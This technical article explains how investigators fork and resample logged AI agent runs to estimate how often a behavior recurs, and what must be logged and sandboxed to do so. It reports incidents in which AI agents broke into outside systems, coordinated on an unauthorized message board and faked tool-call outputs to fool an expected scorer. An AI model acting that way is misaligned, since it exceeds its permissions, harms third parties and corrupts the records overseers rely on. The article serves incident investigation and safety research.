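# Forking and resampling logged AI agent runs to estimate how often a behavior recurs

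## What it means to fork and resample an agent run

Forking and resampling is a method for estimating how often an AI agent would repeat something it did once. An investigator cuts the record of a finished run at a chosen point, gives the model everything before the cut, and has it continue from there many times. The share of continuations in which the behavior recurs is its recurrence rate. Agents now work on live websites and in other people's files, and when one does something striking there, its developer usually has only one record of it. Anthropic was in that position in 2026, when its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

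### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model inside a program that can act on what the model writes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this program for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". If it returns a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a reply with no tool call.

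Anthropic's documentation for its own agent software gives a small example of the same loop. A user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads two files. Next it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which now pass. Finally, it writes a sentence to the user. Each of these four passes is one action, consisting of the model's reasoning and the tool call or message that follows. The transcript is the recorded sequence of instructions, reasoning, actions and tool outputs. The environment is everything the agent acts on or hears from, including people.

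The model keeps no memory between calls. Codex sends the whole history with every request, and Bolin points out that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The transcript up to a given action therefore contains nearly everything the model received when it produced the next one. Long runs are an exception because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a run approaches that limit, the program replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step both companies call compaction.

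### Why one transcript is a single draw

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each next token the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, then

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

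Suppose that at temperature *T* = 1 the next word is "archive" with probability 90% and "delete" with probability 10%. At *T* = 0.5, the odds in favor of "archive" rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and the probability of "delete" drops to about 1%. At *T* = 2, the odds fall to 3:1, and the probability of "delete" rises to 25%. At *T* = 0, the model always takes the token with the highest score, according to the University of New Mexico's guide to language models. Even that setting does not guarantee identical output, according to the programming site Real Python. Many current models don't let users choose it. Anthropic's API returns an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 5, as it did on Opus 4.7.

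Chance also comes in through the environment. A search engine returns different results on Tuesday, or a customer writes back sooner. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that small differences in tool outputs can send two runs apart even when the model itself decodes deterministically. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Branching On-Policy Distillation*, put both sources into one expression. With *x* for the task, *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the model's responses and *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on for what the environment returns, the probability of a whole run is

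P(*y*₁ | *x*) · P(*o*₁ | *x*, *y*₁) · P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁, *o*₁) · …

A transcript records one value for each term, but not the other values the term could have taken or how likely they were.

An agent's actions can vary widely between runs of the same task. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions to answer by searching a fixed set of documents, and ran each question ten times per model at a temperature of 0.7. Over ten runs of the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions, and Llama 3.1 70B produced 4.2. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, removed variation in the environment by using simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. Across 1,140 runs of six models at a temperature of 1, pairs of runs mostly called the same tools in the same order, scoring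 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical sequences. They agreed less on the arguments, such as the search terms, dates and names in each call, where the score was 0.69.

In Yagubyan's tasks, the differences in arguments hardly affected success. They would matter much more for an agent with permission to delete files, because the argument determines which file is deleted. Both studies used short tasks and models that newer ones have since surpassed. Yagubyan's tasks typically took two or three tool calls, so the finding that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps is weak evidence about long runs. A run of several hundred actions has many more points where it can diverge from another run of the same task.

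### A deleted spreadsheet

Suppose an agent runs a small online shop. Over 600 actions it answers customers, updates prices and reorders stock. At action 411 it lists a folder and finds two stock spreadsheets with nearly the same name. At action 412 it deletes the older one, which the shop shares with a supplier who still depends on it.

The supplier complains, and the owner reads the transcript. Just before deleting the file, the agent describes it in its reasoning as an outdated duplicate. That motive is understandable, but the reasoning would read the same whether the deletion was almost certain at that point or had a one-in-a-thousand chance. If most runs that reach this folder delete the file, the owner should expect it to happen again and remove the agent's permission to delete files. If three in a hundred do, the owner may never see another deletion, but a developer whose agents reach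 such a folder ten thousand times would see about three hundred. If hundreds of attempts fail to reproduce the deletion, it was probably a very unlikely sample or the result of conditions that the attempts did not recreate.

### Four ways to run it again

AgentLens, a research tool from the AI security company Dreadnode, offers four ways to make those attempts. According to Dreadnode's *Changelog* (2026), the company first released it in March 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Code and added support for OpenAI's Codex in June. The table shows how each of the four would apply to the shop with a hundred samples, assuming that each branch (one new continuation from the chosen point) runs for 20 actions.

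| Way to run again | Name in AgentLens | Do tools run? | New actions for 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one model call | Turn resample | No | 100 |
| Repeat it with edited input | Intervention | No | 100 per version |
| Branch mid-run | Turn replay | Yes | 2,000 |
| Rerun the whole task | Session resample | Yes | 60,000 |

An investigator can repeat a single call by resending the exact request that led to action 412 a hundred times and reading the answers. No tools run, so no files are at risk. Dreadnode's *Resampling & Replay* recommends this for a quick check on how much the model varies at one decision. If the model requests the deletion in 60 of the hundred answers, the deletion was a likely choice at that moment. But in some of the other 40, the model may ask to open the spreadsheet first, and a single call cannot show whether the deletion would have followed one action later.

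The investigator can also edit the input before resending it, by changing a tool result, the agent's earlier visible text or the standing instructions. In the shop example, the edited folder listing might include a note that the supplier changed the older sheet yesterday. If deletion requests then fall from 60% to 5% of samples, the missing information was a large part of the cause. The 5% doesn't estimate how often the shop loses files, because the agent never saw the edited listing in the original run.

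Editing has also become harder since AgentLens came out. According to its documentation, investigators can freely edit everything except the model's private reasoning, which is locked by a cryptographic signature that Anthropic's servers check. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes a stricter check, under which a request fails if someone changes the instructions, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back reasoning from after that point in the run. The investigator can have the affected reasoning dropped instead, but the model then continues without it, which adds a second change to the intended one.

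**Branching mid-run** lets the agent keep working after the transcript is cut. AgentLens truncates the transcript, restores the files in a separate copy for each branch, gives the model the original output of the last tool call and lets it continue with working tools. The fork point is where the original record ends and the new continuations begin, and the prefix is the record up to that point. Branches capture deletions that come a few actions late and show whether the agent notices its mistake and restores the file. If 70 of 100 branches delete the spreadsheet within 20 actions, the estimated chance of deletion within 20 actions of that fork point is 70%.

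Chen and colleagues, who fork runs to train small models, state that the average over branches is an unbiased estimate for that prefix if the restored environment behaves as it would have in an uninterrupted run. This holds even though the investigator chose the fork point after reading the transcript, because the estimate treats the original run as fixed and averages only the new branches. The original deletion must therefore be left out of the count. In practice the condition is hard to meet. Dreadnode marks this feature as experimental and warns that it cannot undo effects outside the working folder, such as network requests. For example, it could not recall an email the agent had already sent to the supplier.

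**Rerunning the whole task.** All hundred branches share the same 411 actions, so they can't show how often the agent gets into that position. A rerun starts the task from the beginning and may diverge from the original at the first tool call. Suppose only one rerun in fifty encounters two look-alike spreadsheets. The expected deletion rate per run is then 0.7 × 0.02, or 1.4%, plus any deletions that happen in other ways. The deletion would be common in that situation but rare across runs of the task, so a report that gave only one of the two rates would mislead the owner.

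Reruns measure the second figure directly, but a hundred of them would take 60,000 actions to produce one or two deletions, too few to study what caused them. Dreadnode ranks branching, rather than the full rerun, as its highest-fidelity method because a branch starts with the recorded conversation and files already in place. For a behavior that appeared late in a long run, branching is usually the only practical way to see it more than a handful of times.

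### Where the method comes from

Programmers developed ways to return to an earlier moment of a run for debugging. A program whose parts run in parallel can fail once and then work on the next try, leaving no failure to inspect. *Execution replay and debugging* (2000), a survey, describes how to record enough about an execution to repeat it deterministically. The debugger rr, described in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017), is a widely used tool for this. As *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) explains, rr intercepts operating system requests whose results could vary, records those results and the order in which the program's parts ran, and reuses both during replay. This removes chance to reproduce one failure exactly. Forking an agent run similarly fixes everything before the fork point, but lets what follows vary by chance.

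Sampling many futures from one saved state has a separate history. Programs for backgammon and Go have long evaluated a position by playing it out many times and averaging the results. Chen and colleagues cite tree search and branching reinforcement learning as forerunners of their method. Both explore alternatives from a shared starting point.

Researchers then applied the idea to text written by language models. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues took one answer from GPT-3.5 and resampled the rest of it from each token. On one question, the correct name was the most likely answer until the 34th token, after which nearly all continuations ended in the same wrong name. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues drew 100 continuations at each sentence of 20 math solutions by a reasoning model. They compared the final answers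 when the model wrote a given sentence with those when it wrote one with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or backtracked on an earlier step shifted the answer more than calculations did. A follow-up, *Thought Branches* (2025), found that when researchers remove a sentence from a reasoning model's text, the model often expresses the same idea later.

In all three studies, the text was the entire state, so anyone with the prefix could continue from it. The shop agent's prefix refers to a folder, a price list and a supplier's inbox that exist outside the text, so restarting from action 411 also requires a record of their state at that point.

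## What has to be recorded so that a run can be restarted

Restarting a run requires a higher standard of logging than working out what happened in it. The log must let an investigator restore the model and its environment to their state at a given action and let the run continue from there.

A published record of a July 2026 intrusion meets the first standard but not the second. Agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from 17,613 logged actions, sorted into nine phases over five days. Readers can watch a playback of the intruder moving from system to system, with samples of the commands it ran.

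Hugging Face's log of the attack can't be used to fork a run. A company under attack can record the commands that reach its servers, but not the attacker's instructions or reasoning. Hugging Face also removed or altered credentials and hostnames before publishing the log, so commands that depend on them would fail even on a perfect copy of its systems. It is unclear from the log how many agents took part. Hugging Face refers to a single agent, while *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 700.

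Two of these investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI gave them records from the agents' side, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning and a copy of a message board that the agents had used, without permission, to coordinate. These records are much closer to what a restart requires, but they still have gaps.

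### The state of a run

To restart a run, an investigator needs a record of everything that could affect what the model does next or what its tools return. That includes information about the model, the program that runs it, and the environment. In the table below, a snapshot is a saved copy of the environment's state that the investigator can restore.

| Item | How to capture it | What happens if it is lost |
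|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Log the full version name with every call | Branches measure a different model |
| System prompt and tool definitions | Save them as sent | The model follows other rules or lacks a tool |
| Sampling settings | Save them with each request | The probabilities of rare actions shift |
| Safety filters around the model | Log which ones were on | A filter stops branches that should have continued |
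| Full reasoning | Store every block unchanged | The API rejects the prefix, or the model loses its plans |
| Context after each compaction | Save the whole new context | The model knows too much or too little |
| Remaining budget | Log the program's counters | The agent takes more or fewer risks |
| Files | Take a snapshot after each change | Tools return errors or later versions |
| Running processes | Save the machine's memory | Background jobs disappear |
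| Clock | Put a time on every action | Deadlines and waiting times change |
| Network replies | Record requests and responses | Websites return today's content |
| Accounts | Record permissions and login state | Logins fail |
| Memory notes | Copy them with the files | The agent forgets, or reads notes from its own future |
| Messages from people and other agents | Save them with sending and reading times | Nobody answers, or answers come too early |

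### Settings around the model

The name of a model may not be enough to identify it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering, without changing the model's name. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, therefore ask that every incident report give the exact version of both the model and the system around it. The exact version of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, matters too. They cite xAI's May 2025 change to the system prompt of its Grok chatbot, after which Grok brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who restarted one of those conversations with the previous prompt would probably conclude that the behavior had been a fluke.

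Ezell and colleagues also want reports to include the temperature and the random seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of random draws. The seed helps to reproduce one particular output, but resampling can do without it. Resampling needs fresh draws from the same probabilities, so it does need the original temperature.

Safety filters are easy to forget to record because they aren't part of the model. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests. Wijk and colleagues think those classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. If someone restarted one of these runs through the public service, the classifiers would stop the branches early, and the recurrence rate would be low because of the filters rather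 than the model's own tendencies. The investigators also triggered the classifiers when they used Sol to analyze the transcripts, until OpenAI gave them access to Sol without the classifiers.

The remaining budget can matter as much as any instruction. Agents in this test had different budgets, and many reasoned about how much they had left. Some asked others to run experiments that could ruin the volunteer's own task but would give the group information, and they looked for agents that were nearly out of budget. One agent hesitated because it had a lot left, then agreed after others pressed it. If that run were branched with a nearly empty budget, the model would face a different choice.

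### Context after compaction

If the agent's context was compacted before the fork point, the log has to include the exact summary that replaced the earlier actions, because the full transcript no longer matches the model's input. The summary was sampled, so regenerating it would produce different wording and might omit different details.

Suppose the supplier tells the shop agent at action 120 that both sides use the older stock spreadsheet. At action 300 the program compacts the context, and the summary omits this message. At action 412 the agent deletes the spreadsheet. An investigator who has the full transcript but not the summary might give the model all 411 earlier actions. The model would then see the supplier's message, and perhaps only two branches in a hundred would delete the spreadsheet. The agent in the field run no longer had the message in its context, so its chance of deleting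 the spreadsheet may have been far higher.

Saving the exact context after each compaction avoids this, and may be the only way to recover that context later. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the compacted history includes an encrypted item that an investigator cannot reconstruct from the readable part of the transcript.

### Signed and encrypted reasoning

An agent's reasoning carries its plans from one action to the next. If the shop agent decided at action 405 to clear out old files before placing an order, that decision may exist only in its reasoning. If the run is restarted without that reasoning, the agent could be less likely to delete the files.

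To keep a Claude model's reasoning, the investigator has to send it back unchanged. The reasoning carries a signature that prevents editing, so the log has to include the signature as well as the text. Dreadnode warns that the API rejects a block without its signature, even if the text is intact, and nobody outside Anthropic can make a new valid one. Some blocks arrive fully encrypted, and these must also be returned unchanged even though investigators can't read them.

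A log that keeps only the readable text can be used to analyze the agent's motives, but not to restart the run faithfully. Routine processing can also prevent a restart. For example, if a privacy tool replaces a customer's name in the reasoning with a placeholder, the reasoning no longer matches its signature. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports contain redacted activity logs, which is sensible for documents that many people will read. The developer still needs to keep the unredacted original under tighter control, because the run can't be restarted from the redacted log.

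These records must also exist before anyone knows that the run will matter. Dreadnode's tool can repeat a single model call only if the user turned on API request capture in the original configuration. It needs the transcript and a history of the files to branch mid-run. An owner who learns of the deletion a week later can't turn on either kind of recording retroactively.

### Processes, accounts and other agents

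In the OpenAI incident, saving only the environment's files would have missed a good deal, including a background process that one agent had started. The process posted to the message board whenever a program called tar ran, and it posted a message about three and a half hours after that agent's transcript ended. A copy of the disk might hold the script, but it wouldn't show that the script was running. To restore the running process, the investigator would need an image of the machine's memory.

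An account's access can change even when nobody touches the agent's machine. On July 13 Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, and some agents noticed that their stolen credentials had stopped working. Branches from July 11 that used the same credentials today would fail at the first login. If the investigator scored them for successful break-ins, the recurrence rate would be zero because of Hugging Face's repairs. The record should include what each account could do at the time, so that a stand-in account in the branches' environment can be given the same permissions.

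In this case, other agents were a large part of each agent's environment. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face's servers and another posted a working reproduction, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at that stage soon took part in the attack. A branch that restored an agent's own files but gave it an empty message board would remove much of what drew it into the attack.

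Restoring the board to its state at the fork point is harder than copying it. OpenAI took its copy on July 20, a week after the last events that Wijk and colleagues examined. The entries are timestamped, so an investigator could remove everything newer than the fork point. But OpenAI has said that by July 19 agents had administrator permissions on the computers that hosted the board, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. The investigators saw failed attempts to do so but no successful ones, and judged material changes unlikely.

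The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated these from moments when an agent saw the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They spaced the actions between those moments evenly. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and predicted each from its neighbors. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The hidden times came disproportionately from stretches where known times were close together.

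Approximate times are good enough for a history of the incident but may not be for a restart. In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or more than six a minute, so with a five-minute error a branch could read about thirty messages too many or too few. Recording the time of each action as it happened would have avoided the problem with almost no extra work.

### When the transcript is wrong

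A complete transcript can still misrepresent the environment. The agents in this incident developed ways of faking tool calls because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. OpenAI ran no such check. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%) contain clear evidence of faking. Wijk and colleagues expect the true share to be somewhat higher because the AI classifier they used missed several cases, including one by the agent that founded the message board. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones designed to be harder to detect.

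In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that prints the word REAL and then waits, but the recorded output is SPOOFTEST. That output came from a hidden background process the agent had set up beforehand, and the command shown in the transcript never ran. Another agent tried the technique on a command that should have created a file. The command is in the transcript, but the file was never created.

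Rebuilding an environment from the transcript alone by running the logged commands again would create the file, so the branches would start in an environment that the original agent never worked in. A snapshot of the actual disk would preserve the correct state. The prefix remains usable, because the technique did not let agents see any output that is missing from the transcript. The model did read SPOOFTEST, so a branch should get the same text.

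Resets caused a different kind of mismatch. The agents worked in containers, which are isolated compartments on a larger machine, and these sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state. A reset erased the latest part of the transcript and set the agent's memory back to match, but messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board. In its reasoning, one agent mentioned finding messages that it had written but did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board. When they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the actions that had produced them, they found the actions for 93. Two of the others fell in erased stretches, and three came after the end of the relevant transcript.

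To fork such a run just after a reset, an investigator has to combine the shortened transcript with the later state of the board. Adding the erased actions back to the transcript would give the agent memories it didn't have, and rolling the board back to match the transcript would remove the messages that puzzled it.

### The model must still be available

Resampling a run requires access to the model that produced it, even if the record is perfect. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were instances of an unreleased OpenAI research model, which Wijk and colleagues call HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". They could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because after the incident the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". That wording suggests that OpenAI kept a copy, so the obstacle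 may be permission to use it.

GPT-5.6 Sol was available, and it had produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the largest set OpenAI supplied. Forking those runs could in principle have estimated how Sol behaves in that position. Having Sol continue HPIM's transcripts would instead have measured how Sol continues another model's work.

The incident contained many runs that began in similar ways, which is more than an investigator usually has. Of the active agents, 90% joined the attack, but they read one another's messages and took assignments from one another, so their decisions weren't independent and the 90% can't be treated as a recurrence rate. If one early discovery had failed, most of them might never have turned to Hugging Face that day. Testing this would have required restarting the runs with the model.

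METR asked for broader access in late July, shortly before the investigation began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behavior in similar situations. It also wants them to have complete transcripts, or environments in which they can reconstruct the incident. METR asks for staff interviews and permission to search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training. For a deeper inquiry, it suggests ablations, in which the developer removes parts of the training data to see how the resulting model differs. METR expects a full investigation of this kind to take weeks or months.

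The August investigation took six days on OpenAI's premises. The investigators received transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but they had to request data from OpenAI's systems and could not retrieve it themselves. The agreed scope excluded the causes in training and whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances. Forking with an edited prefix would be a natural way to study the second question, and it would have required HPIM.

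Developers retire old models partly because keeping them in service ties up expensive hardware. Storing a model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, is much cheaper. In November 2025, Anthropic pledged to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This makes later restarts possible for most models that its customers use, although Anthropic did not promise outsiders access.

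Agents that misbehave during testing may run on versions that such a pledge doesn't clearly cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one of Anthropic's own incidents involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a version saved before training finished. Anthropic would need that checkpoint to resample the run, because the released Opus 4.6 may behave differently. Even with the same weights, different software or hardware can slightly change a model's outputs.

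### What to keep, and for how long

Ezell and colleagues give the most systematic account of what developers should keep. They trace agent incidents to three kinds of causes: system factors such as training and standing instructions, contextual factors such as a malicious web page, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. They then ask what information an investigator would need to test each explanation.

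An incident report should give the exact versions used, the non-sensitive runtime settings, and the parts of the activity log that can be shared. It should also describe each tool, including its version, what it let the agent do, what access it required and what it collected about the user. For investigators, the developer should keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers, and a log of changes between versions. The developer should also keep a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

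This list covers most of what has to be recorded about the model, but less of what has to be recorded about the environment. The paper states that a reconstruction requires the model's complete inputs and access to the same version, and it proposes secure programs to give investigators that access. A written description is enough to recreate a shopping cart, but not a computer with thousands of files and several running programs. For agents that work on whole machines, developers would have to add snapshots to the list.

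Complete records are also a privacy risk. The shop agent's transcript contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, and its snapshots contain the whole inbox. Resampling adds to the exposure, since a hundred branches send the same personal details through the model at least a hundred more times. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for a limited default period and extending it if an investigation becomes necessary. They suggest longer default periods for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money. They cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and up to two years after a detected violation. Some approved customers had agreements under which the developer stored nothing, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may then be impossible.

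An incident can go unnoticed for much longer than 30 days. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint reached outside systems in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered this in August, after scanning about 481 million transcripts. The transcripts came from cybersecurity evaluations, where customers' privacy is less of an obstacle to keeping records. If a 30-day limit had applied, the transcript of the incident would have been deleted about six months before the discovery.

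Text is cheap to store if the developer avoids repetition. Suppose the shop agent's 600 actions each add 1,000 tokens, and ignore compaction. Saving every request in full means saving the first action 600 times, the second 599 times and so on, for a total of

1,000 × (600 × 601) / 2 ≈ 180 million tokens.

Because each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, the developer can instead save only the new tokens each time, 600,000 in total. At four bytes per token, that reduces the log from about 720 megabytes to 2.4. After a compaction, the prompt no longer begins with a copy of the previous one, so the developer has to save the whole new context. Reading the logs costs far more than storing them. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in API credits, mostly to have AI agents analyze transcripts that often ran to many millions of tokens each.

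Snapshots take more space. If the shop agent's computer has 8 gigabytes of memory, a full memory image after each of 600 actions would take 4.8 terabytes before compression. Dreadnode's tool saves much less because it records only files, and only at actions where it detects a write to them. A restart uses the latest snapshot at or before the fork point. That suits a coding agent that mostly edits files. For an agent that starts background programs or works through a browser, a developer could save full images only before risky steps such as deletions, payments and outgoing messages. Forks from other points would then start from a less exact state.

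## Giving each branch an environment to act in

When a branch calls a tool, something has to answer. In the field run the real environment answered, and it also changed: the call that deleted the spreadsheet returned a short confirmation and left one file fewer in the folder. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, express this as

(*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ) = *P*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ),

where *a*ₜ is the tool call, *o*ₜ is the output the model reads, *s*ₜ is the state of the environment afterwards, and *P* stands for whatever carries out the call. To branch at action 412, an investigator needs the state after action 411 and some version of *P*. Restoring a snapshot recreates the state and lets real tools run on it. Returning recorded responses replaces *P* with a lookup in the log, and a tool simulator replaces it with a language model's guess.

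### Why branches should not use live systems

Branches that act in the real environment can interfere with each other and affect people outside the experiment, although using that environment as it is today would be simpler. If a hundred branches of the shop run had access to the real folder, inbox and payment account, the first branch to delete the spreadsheet would remove it for the other 99, and the supplier could receive a hundred emails about one order.

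Restored agents can also get past protections against duplicate payments. Many payment services use a unique reference for each request and ignore repeats. An ordinary program that restarts sends the old reference again. A restored agent rewrites the request, often with a new reference, in which case the service treats it as a new payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank. All ten restored runs paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did.

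If the agent used a one-time approval after the fork point, restoring the snapshot also brings back that approval, unused. In the same study, both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the server checked only its signature, but the server rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used approvals. An investigator should therefore replace real credentials in the snapshot with ones that work only on stand-in services.

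The risk is greatest when the behavior under study is harmful. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) points out that an unreleased model with live access could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI saw a minor case when it replayed some internal runs to try out a new monitoring system. A model found that a resource from the original run was missing and logged in to other live machines without a good reason.

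The investigator has to block the network from outside the agent's machine and check the block before starting the first branch, because telling the model that it has no live access is not enough. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, agents were told in their prompts that there was no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that fifteen outside systems installed. Branches of that run could publish it again if their machine had the same misconfiguration.

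### Restored snapshots

Dreadnode's AgentLens saves and restores files with git, a program for tracking changes to code. It keeps the saved versions in a hidden git repository and gives each branch its own folder. The folders share one store of past versions, so the history doesn't have to be copied for each branch. Each branch also gets its own hidden repository, so the investigator can fork it again.

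This uses few resources for an agent that mostly edits text. But each folder needs its own copy of every current file, even those the branch doesn't change, and Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *TimeTravelContainer* that git handles large binary files poorly. Copying files also doesn't preserve running programs, such as the background process in the OpenAI incident.

A full memory image keeps those programs, but saving and loading one is slow when they hold many gigabytes. Guo and colleagues at Nvidia avoid most of the copying with software that forks a running container, including its programs, memory, files and internal network. The branches share memory at first. When a branch first writes to a page, a block of 4 kilobytes, it gets its own copy of that page. Files work similarly, so the time and space a branch needs depend mainly on how much it changes. The software needs no administrator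 rights because it builds on gVisor, a Google program that imitates the core of Linux and therefore already holds the state of everything in the container.

The tests used chip-design programs, which keep large amounts of data in memory. The table compares forking with saving a session to disk and loading it into a new process.

| Measurement | Save and reload | Live fork |
|---|---|---|
| Time to copy a session, smaller design | 86.5 s | 1.03 s |
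| Time to copy a session, larger design | 185.7 s | 3.01 s |
| Memory for six copies, smaller design, at the start | 25.1 GB | 7.5 GB |
| The same after each copy had done some work | 27.9 GB | 12.2 GB |
| Memory for six copies, larger design, at the start | 50.1 GB | 14.0 GB |
| The same after each copy had done some work | 62.4 GB | 40.9 GB |

The savings shrink as the copies diverge, most clearly for the larger design. Guo and colleagues also timed ten rounds of design checks with a program that normally restarts for every candidate. Forking a running copy instead of restarting cut the time from 23.7 to 2.5 hours on the largest design and roughly halved it on the smallest. These tests all replayed fixed tool operations without a language model. A real agent also waits for the model at every action, so its run would speed up less.

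To investigate an incident this way, the field run must already be inside such a container. The software can pause a fork, or write its private memory to disk and restore it later, so a developer could fork the run before each deletion or payment and keep the copy. Guo and colleagues describe pausing and saving branches that sit idle during a search, but they don't test copies that have to last for months.

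Yuan and colleagues use forks to train a tool-using model. At a chosen decision, their system stores the text the model sees separately from the state of the environment. It keeps the original decision, samples several alternatives, and restores the stored state before trying each one. Every branch runs to its end, and a program checks whether the task succeeded. Comparing the branches produced 1,150 pairs of better and worse decisions for training.

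An investigator needs the same separation. If only the text goes back to the fork point, each branch starts in whatever environment the previous one left behind. Restoring the environment works here because the forks take place in synthetic environments with a reset function, which a supplier's inbox lacks. The design would still distort a recurrence rate, because the model always takes its most likely next token after the sampled decision, which removes much of the variation the investigator wants to measure.

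Like AgentLens, these systems cannot undo effects outside the copy. The restored state may also refer to outside things that have since changed. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of rollback in agents, found 1,357 references to outside context in saved agent state. For example, the shop agent's notes might include an instruction to use the supplier's current price list. The restored note would be identical, but the list may have changed.

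*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) surveys systems that deal with outside effects. One holds outgoing actions in an outbox until they pass a check. Another records how to reverse each outside change, for example by canceling an order, but this works only if a reversal exists and succeeds. An outbox suits branches better because their actions never have to be sent. When a shop branch emails the supplier, a stand-in mail server can accept the message, return the usual confirmation and keep the text for the grader, but the supplier will not reply.

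### Recorded responses

The log already contains responses to many of the tool calls a branch will make. Returning these logged responses uses almost no resources and cannot harm anyone. It also preserves the conditions of the original run, including prices, search results and error messages that the live services would no longer return.

In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) use recorded responses to test repairs to an agent's code. Their software records the input and output each time the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses which step comes next. Later, a developer picks which of these steps to run live, and the software returns the recorded outputs for the rest. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay.

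In one of their six test incidents, which resembles the shop's, an agent's tool removes a file that a live system needs. The developer adds a check to the deletion tool and wants to know whether it would have prevented the loss. The replay takes the model's original request from the record, runs the new tool code on it, and lets the model respond to the result. In all six incidents, the old code failed the test and the repaired code passed. Both versions failed under a comparison method that took every output from the record, because it never ran the tool and returned the recorded bad result.

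Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. Their tests caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. But the agents had only three steps each, and a fixed program stood in for the model, so these results show that the mechanism works but not how well it would work with a model whose output varies. Recording adds little overhead, about 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per step.

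To estimate a recurrence rate, the investigator has to do the opposite, running the model live and replaying recorded tool outputs. This is harder because a live model can make any tool call, including ones that aren't in the record. Chawla and Koul's software returns each tool's recorded outputs in order, so the third call to a tool gets that tool's third output. It raises an error if the number of calls differs from the record, but this check doesn't detect reordered calls or changed arguments. If a shop branch opened the newer spreadsheet where the original run had opened the older one, it would receive the older one's contents.

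A lookup for branches therefore has to match the tool's name and full arguments, and also account for what the branch has done so far. Once a branch deletes the older spreadsheet, the recorded folder listing is out of date, even if the branch makes exactly the same call that produced it.

Agents often vary the arguments of their calls, as Yagubyan's did, so a branch soon makes a call that has no exact match. The investigator then has several options.

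A branch can stop when it makes a call that the log didn't record. This avoids inventing a result, but the stopped branches must stay in the count. Suppose 30 of 100 branches stop this way and 56 of the other 70 delete the spreadsheet. Dropping the 30 would give a rate of 80%. The investigator should instead report a range from 56%, if none of the stopped branches would have deleted the spreadsheet, to 86%, if all of them would have.

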